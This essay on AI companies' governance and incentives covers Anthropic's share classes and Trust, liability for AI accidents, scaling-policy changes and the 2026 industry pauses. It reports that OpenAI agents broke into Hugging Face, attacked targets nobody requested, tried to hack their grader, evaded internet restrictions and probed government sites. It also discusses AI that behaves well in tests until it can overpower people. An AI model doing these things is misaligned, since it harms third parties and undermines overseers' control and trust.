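Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom than most to put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. Because the company is a public benefit corporation, they must balance those returns against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware's courts will generally accept the balance the directors choose if they are well informed and have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People who bear the risk but own no shares therefore have no way under this law to make the directors act carefully.

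The company has five kinds of share, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
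| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trustees choose all but three of the company's directors. A general vote elects those three, and the founders' single share decides that vote. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Buyers who thought the board was wasting money on safety could sell their shares, but they could not replace the directors.

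The company argues that this arrangement keeps people who care about the mission in charge. In its filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each founder has about 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them, which would leave about $4 billion. The single Class F share means the founders would not lose control by giving their other shares away. The board has a committee on safety and risk. In Anthropic's first *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress towards its purpose that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

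Critics have long doubted that the Trust has real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the filing, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a similar warning from Harvard Law School. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found no clause in the charter as it stood in early October that let shareholders override the Trust. Any such power had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which was still private. One of the four board seats that gave the Trust its majority was also empty, which left the board split three to three, and the chief executive could break a tie.

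Under the new charter, ordinary investors have little power over the board, so the fear of a Wall Street veto now seems misplaced. But Mowshowitz, who read the new terms, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can protect the company's mission from outsiders but is much less able to protect the public from a mistake by the founders.

He also thinks the trustees look well suited to governance but not to AI safety. One runs a health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve, and one teaches physics at Harvard. They are distinguished and financially independent, but a trustee who wanted to block a model would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's staff for the technical case. The Trust also lacks the kind of public check placed on early nuclear regulators, who had to publish the recommendations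 of a statutory committee of safety advisers.

In practice, Anthropic's directors could delay a profitable model for safety reasons and keep their jobs, as long as the founders agreed. Whether the founders would agree depends on how they weigh the danger against the fear of falling behind, as it did in 2021, when the company had no revenue.

### Does safety earn money?

If customers reward safety, the founders less often have to choose between safety and profit. At the end of September, about 250 customers had each paid Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year, and more than 1,900 had paid over $1 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. Companies that spend this much use the product for important work, and they lose money when it gives false information or leaks a client's records. Tsoy's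 model predicts that they will pay for reliability. Some safety work is also a product. Anthropic reports that cybersecurity teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

Third-quarter results suggest that usefulness matters more to customers than a company's concern about safety. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to users who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by a competing OpenAI model. He also mentions complaints about how long one product retained customers' data, which a cautious company might defend as a safety measure. The figures do not show that customers stayed with Anthropic because it worries more about catastrophe.

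Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a better test because the company knowingly gave up business. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful military use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War declared the company a supply chain risk. Courts have since split on whether the department could do so, and Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection. Its quarterly revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Anthropic could therefore afford the refusal, but there is no sign that it was profitable, and demand was growing so fast at the time that the company could easily have absorbed almost any loss.

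Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's public purpose. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might pay less for the shares because of it, but Anthropic then sold them above its expected price range. Investors may think safety is good for business, or they may not expect it to cost them much. The second explanation would be less encouraging, because the most important precautions in the race models are the expensive ones.

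### Who would pay for a large accident

Suppose a criminal uses an AI system to shut down a power grid. In most American accident cases, victims would have to prove that the developer was negligent and that its negligence caused their losses. The developer could argue that it took the usual precautions and that the criminal was to blame. Many victims would have lost only income, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence. In the decision formula, r could therefore be low even if everybody knew which model was involved.

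Under strict liability, people harmed by an AI system would not have to prove that the company behind it was careless. Manufacturers already face strict liability for some defective products, but American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a strict liability claim against the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In the European Union, a 2024 directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it is put on the market from 9 December 2026.

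AI companies do pay when victims can prove their losses. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors could identify the exact books, whereas victims of a blackout could not identify the line of code responsible. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records a $450 million instalment in August 2026. The full settlement equals only about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

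California has sued OpenAI over damage done by an AI system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The state's suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. This is close to an ordinary negligence claim, so it may not decide whether a careful developer should pay. But a state can sue without waiting for thousands of people to prove small losses, and if California wins, other AI companies will have reason to expect a higher r. The case is unusually simple because investigators could trace the intrusion to one company's agents.

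Anthropic could now pay a large damages award if a court ordered one. Its roughly $250 billion in cash is about fifteen times the limit on what the whole American nuclear industry would owe after an accident, and could have covered the damage from Fukushima. But the company has promised its suppliers far more than that, and they would compete with victims for its assets if it failed. An accident that caused $2 trillion of harm would leave at least seven-eighths of the losses unpaid.

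In an accident, shareholders could lose the company's market value as well as its cash. At the offer price they had $1.5 trillion at stake, which gives them a much stronger reason to fear an accident than Anthropic's first investors had in 2021, with $124 million invested. Growing richer has made the company less judgment-proof, meaning it can pay more of the damages a court might award. But it has also raised the profit from going ahead, so the net effect on the company's caution is hard to predict.

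Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic accident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate." General Electric had the same problem with nuclear reactors and hesitated until the Price-Anderson Act protected it, whereas Anthropic has gone ahead without any such law. General Electric may have been more cautious because it had a large, safe business to protect, while almost everything Anthropic owns depends on AI. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Google has also gone ahead, with an even larger business at stake than General Electric had.

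Even for smaller accidents, insurance cover is limited. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources gave a much lower figure. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. These clauses mostly affect businesses that use AI. A bank whose policy no longer covers a chatbot's mistakes has good reason to look for a reliable supplier or make the supplier promise to pay for them. But an insurer that excludes the risk does not inspect the system or charge less for a safer one, whereas the Manchester boiler inspectors and New York's fire insurers in effect did.

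### Strine's proposal and the objections

Delaware law governs Anthropic and most other large American companies. In 2025 Leo Strine, the state's former chief justice, argued that companies making dangerous products should be strictly liable for the harm those products cause, and that the well-funded owners of thinly funded shell companies should be liable too.

Strict liability and parent-company liability depend on each other. Shavell showed that strict liability can lead a firm with few assets to take no care at all, so applying it only to a shell company might make matters worse. If victims could also collect from a rich parent company, the group would have to count the whole expected harm, which would be enough to stop the project in the worked example at the start of this history.

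The proposal fits Google's AI laboratory easily, because a rich parent company owns all of it and supervises it. It fits Anthropic less easily, because the founders control the general vote through a share with no claim on profits, the Trust elects most of the board but has no money at stake, and Amazon and Google have money at stake but almost no votes. At Anthropic, a rule aimed at owners who control a company would mostly apply to the seven founders, who plan to give away most of their wealth.

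Making all shareholders liable would reach far more money. Suppose an accident did $2 trillion of harm, Anthropic paid $250 billion, and shareholders owed the rest in proportion to their holdings, as Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991. Google, which holds a seventh of the shares, would owe about $235 billion, nearly two years of its parent's profit. Under such a rule, it would presumably have asked hard questions about safety before investing. But a person who had bought $1,000 of shares at the offer price would lose that investment and owe almost $1,200 more. Many small investors would refuse to buy, and collecting from millions who did would be slow and expensive. These are good reasons to exempt small shareholders, but much weaker reasons to exempt a large shareholder like Google that negotiates its own contracts.

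Strict liability could also prevent worthwhile projects. If innovators keep as little of the value they create as Nordhaus estimated, a firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused might refuse to build something whose benefits to others far exceeded that harm. It could raise its prices to cover the cost, but only if its rivals faced the same liability, and a developer in another country might not. This objection is weaker when the possible harm is enormous, because refusing to build is then more likely to be right.

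Nobody can collect damages after an accident that destroys the courts or kills everyone. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial answer in 2024, suggesting that when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one was possible, courts could add punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for. If a failure did $10 million of harm but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the company would owe about $1 billion extra. That chance is hard to estimate. The Atomic Energy Commission could not do it reliably for reactors, and a court would have even less experience to go on.

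Companies face the same uncertainty when they decide whether to build. A developer that badly underestimates the chance of a disaster will spend too little on prevention, even if it fully expects to pay for the damage and its owners can afford to.

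## AI companies' attempts to slow down, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their most valuable work because they thought it was unsafe to continue. The stoppages lasted weeks, and early that year Anthropic had withdrawn a firmer promise to stop. Decisions like these are better evidence of a company's motives than its prospectus, because by being cautious the company could lose revenue or fall behind its competitors.

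### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. The federal government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. A single company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that protecting a model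 from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company that took the old promise literally might therefore have had to stop indefinitely.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the policy change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

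Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless. Such a race is likely, and close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

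Anthropic's old policy had worked while it was inexpensive to follow. In May 2025 the company introduced safeguards against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and it later described the cost as reasonable. It gave up the unconditional promise before its models became capable enough that keeping it might have been ruinous.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, and a promise nobody could keep would not have protected anyone. But the change also affects other companies. Askell and colleagues showed that a company has reason to be careful when it is confident its rivals will be too, and rivals can't put much confidence in a promise that Anthropic may rewrite when keeping it becomes expensive.

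### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Department of War demanded to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. The company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this kind of surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable to control the weapons.

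The department's contract was worth up to $200 million, less than four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter. The department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk threatened much more revenue, because defence contractors might have had to stop using Claude as well. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department.

Anthropic's refusal, which had no end date, is the clearest case in 2026 of an AI company turning down revenue that a rival could take. However, the dispute was about how a customer could use models that Anthropic had already built, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would hold back from building a more powerful one.

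### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

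According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. It also improved the security around its tests, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the improvements were insufficient. On a weekend in September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* gives another reason for the pause: OpenAI's agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways.

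According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. On 23 October, the company announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

The pauses probably cost OpenAI little revenue, because they affected internal work and the company could keep selling the models it had already released. It lost less than four weeks of development in total, and the August pause covered only part of its training. Cutting off internet access during training may cost more over time, because customers want agents that can work online and OpenAI now has to train them on imitations of the internet.

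OpenAI had strong financial reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into another company's computers, and a second serious break-in would have been hard to defend in court if OpenAI had carried on as before. Stopping was sensible, but we learn little from it about how much profit the company would give up to prevent an accident that hasn't happened.

### The call for a slower pace

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, notes that an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety days earlier. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face break-in. He feared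 that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan had three parts:

- Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the kind of access employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

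Anthropic committed only to giving the outside evaluators access. This would not slow the company down much, but it would let other companies check whether Anthropic was keeping any later agreement. Askell and colleagues had warned that companies might be unable to make such checks.

Others quickly supported the idea of a joint slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. By 14 September, the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). A company gives up almost nothing by supporting a joint slowdown until somebody enforces one. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic had earlier dismissed pausing alone, saying that a pause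 by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted second-hand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Amodei had not supported calls for a pause in 2023 because, he said, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so studying them is useful, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for his company, which was a small challenger in 2023 and a leader by 2026.

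### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic slowed down alone on 30 November, when it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the work will not begin before January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and may wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, which he made "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

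CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei describing two other delays. Anthropic had postponed some releases because the software that detects misuse was not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. These delays may have cost more than the one in pre-training, because they held up models that already existed.

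The cost of the six-week delay depends on how much the new model would have earned. If it would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 20% from the third quarter's rate of about $1.3 billion a week, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion. Anthropic could lose more if a rival released a better model in the meantime and took customers permanently. But it might recover some of the lost time if better security and alignment prevented trouble later.

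Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is a more lasting sacrifice than the six-week pause, because people who can build frontier models are scarce and Amodei said the earlier group would stay in their new jobs indefinitely.

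Amodei also proposed an industry-wide waiting period. After training a much more powerful model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed wait, and the difference is a rough measure of how much competition matters to the company.

The delay nevertheless went further than Anthropic's policy seems to have required. On 10 November the company had said it met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Under the February version, it had to delay only if it was clearly ahead or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards, and neither was evident.

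Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If they had been trading near their offer price, the rise added about $100 billion to the company's value, far more than any plausible cost of waiting six weeks. But Nolan also reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have been reacting to those rumours, or may have taken the announcement as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. The rise shows that a short delay need not frighten shareholders, though they might not accept a long one.

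Customers had less to react to because the delay affected a model they had never used. If a competitor releases a clearly better model while Anthropic waits, that will be a harder test of customers' loyalty.

### Why the companies slowed down

The companies say they slowed down because of the danger. They could also have been worried about lawsuits and new laws, short of computing power, or hoping for a rule that would bind their competitors. These motives can coincide, but they predict different behaviour:

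| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about harm | The company keeps waiting while its safety goals are unmet, even if a rival moves ahead | It resumes on schedule without meeting them |
| Fear of lawsuits or regulation | Its caution fades when legal pressure does | It pays to prevent harms that no court could trace to it |
| Technical or computing limits | Internal records show that the work could not have started on time | Chips and staff were ready |
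| Gain from a rule that binds rivals | It loses interest in the rule when the terms would help its rivals more | It supports terms that would cost it its lead |

Anthropic had been short of computing power in the third quarter. Postponing a large training run could free chips to serve paying customers, so Anthropic may have given up less by delaying than a company with chips to spare would have. But the shortage would not explain why it moved 100 people into safety work. The outside evaluators could help determine whether the shortage motivated the delay if Anthropic showed them when it had planned to start the run and what it used the chips for instead.

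Legal pressure was growing. California sued OpenAI two weeks before the November announcement. Voters had turned against the AI industry in the midterm elections, and according to CyberScoop, the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. A company that expects new laws has reason to help write them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as the beginnings of a framework that Amodei wants Congress to enact.

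Amodei, however, opposes any law that would weaken existing tort liability, and he wants complying companies to remain open to lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). General Electric, by contrast, wanted protection from liability before it built reactors. But Amodei would make companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. This negligence rule would be much less demanding for Anthropic than the strict liability Strine proposes.

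Karpf, who has long criticised the essays of technology executives, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to preserve the companies' positions, with Anthropic at or near the front. That cannot be why Altman and Musk supported the idea, unless they were also content with their positions. A better explanation comes from the race models, in which even selfish companies gain from a common slowdown when they all fear a catastrophe. The companies would also save money on computing, which could benefit them even if the danger were imaginary. This helps explain why Amodei described some forms of coordination as legally difficult, since competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

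Hope for a common rule explains the September appeal better than it explains the November delay, which bound only Anthropic. The company may have delayed to promote such a rule. Amodei has said he wants Anthropic to show other companies that responsible practices are possible. But in Gan's model, a laboratory acting alone would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than eight percentage points. A selfish company that waited six weeks would have to expect an even larger benefit, or believe it would lose far less by waiting than Gan assumes.

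Anthropic may also have wanted to keep its staff. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters and heard from a former employee who had resigned over safety. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Amodei writes that many recruits choose the company because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Anthropic would find it harder to hire these people if it lost its reputation for caution. Some of its caution therefore serves its commercial interests, although researchers would hardly value that reputation unless many of them thought the danger was real.

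Concern about harm probably played a part in the November delay. Anthropic acted before an accident forced it to, when it could have used competition from its rivals as a reason to continue. But it had just completed the largest initial public offering on record, and the delay was only six weeks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but not always. What it does in January will be more informative, especially if its safeguards are still unsatisfactory and OpenAI has released a stronger model.

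### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI will bring great benefits, that careful developers can make it safe, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

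Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of influencing the industry by leading it. Amodei argues that a leading company can set standards that others copy, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. If Anthropic's standards are still far too low, as Mowshowitz thinks, the strategy speeds up development while spreading safeguards that would not prevent a catastrophe. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though he thinks this works less well. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how quickly OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

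Competition from Chinese developers limits how much American companies are willing to slow down. Anthropic's voluntary measures do not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei leaves agreements with China to governments. Meanwhile, he supports continued restrictions on exports of the advanced chips that Chinese companies need. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not slow AI development in either country. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If they are right, fear of China does not justify refusing a six-week delay, though it might still prevent a delay of several years.

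### Whether accidents teach firms in time

Engineers learned to make boilers safer partly by studying explosions, and deaths per mile on American steamboats fell over several decades. Investigators now work much faster. The Franklin Institute needed about five years to test the popular theories about exploding boilers, whereas METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August, within about two months. Amodei wrote that every frontier company, not only the one responsible, should behave as though the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

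OpenAI's own record is less reassuring. It knew about the break-in in July, and had already paused some training and tightened its security when another agent escaped its restrictions in September. It cut off internet access only in October, although it was already obvious that an agent without an internet connection would find it harder to attack other people's computers. The company evidently valued that access enough to keep it until less drastic measures had failed. Steamboat owners took far longer to adopt the doctor pump, but for a similar reason, since they had to pay for it.

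Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that learning from mistakes will eventually fail. Developers can correct their mistakes while an AI is too weak to overpower humanity. But at some point they will rely on their methods with an AI that is strong enough to do so, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be left to try again. Soares and Yudkowsky compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair once it is far away. Lessons from earlier accidents help only if they still hold for a much more capable system, and such a system might strategically behave well in tests while it is still unable to overpower humanity.

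Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they do not assume this would lead to superintelligence, and they think that people and organisations, which change slowly, will largely determine how fast AI affects the world. That would give institutions time to adapt. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. If hospitals can keep working during a cyberattack and power companies can restore a failed grid quickly, an accident does less harm and people can learn from it.

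The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. It was a small, recoverable failure that led to an investigation, two pauses and a change in how OpenAI trains its models, and Kapoor and colleagues' argument depends on such failures occurring. But the agents did something their developer neither requested nor wanted, and the first repair failed against a later agent. Soares and Yudkowsky would expect this if developers are patching individual failures without understanding their causes. Running an AI on an isolated computer is also a poor test of their main claim, because isolation prevents harm without making the AI more trustworthy.

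Anthropic and its critics disagree most about whether a warning will always come before an irrecoverable disaster. Anthropic cannot show that one will, nor can its critics show otherwise. Even if warnings do come, the speed of repair matters. OpenAI took about three months after the break-in to cut off internet access. At that speed, companies would have time for only two to four rounds of accident and repair if Amodei is right that agents that could take over the internet would arrive 6 to 12 months after his September essay.

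Governments are usually slower than companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Congress took 36 years to pass an effective steamboat law after the *Washington* exploded, although boats kept blowing up throughout that time. Hospitals and power companies can build resilience to cyberattacks without knowing which AI system will cause them or waiting for Congress to regulate AI companies. Resilience would limit the damage from most accidents, but not from an AI that could overcome every defence people had prepared.
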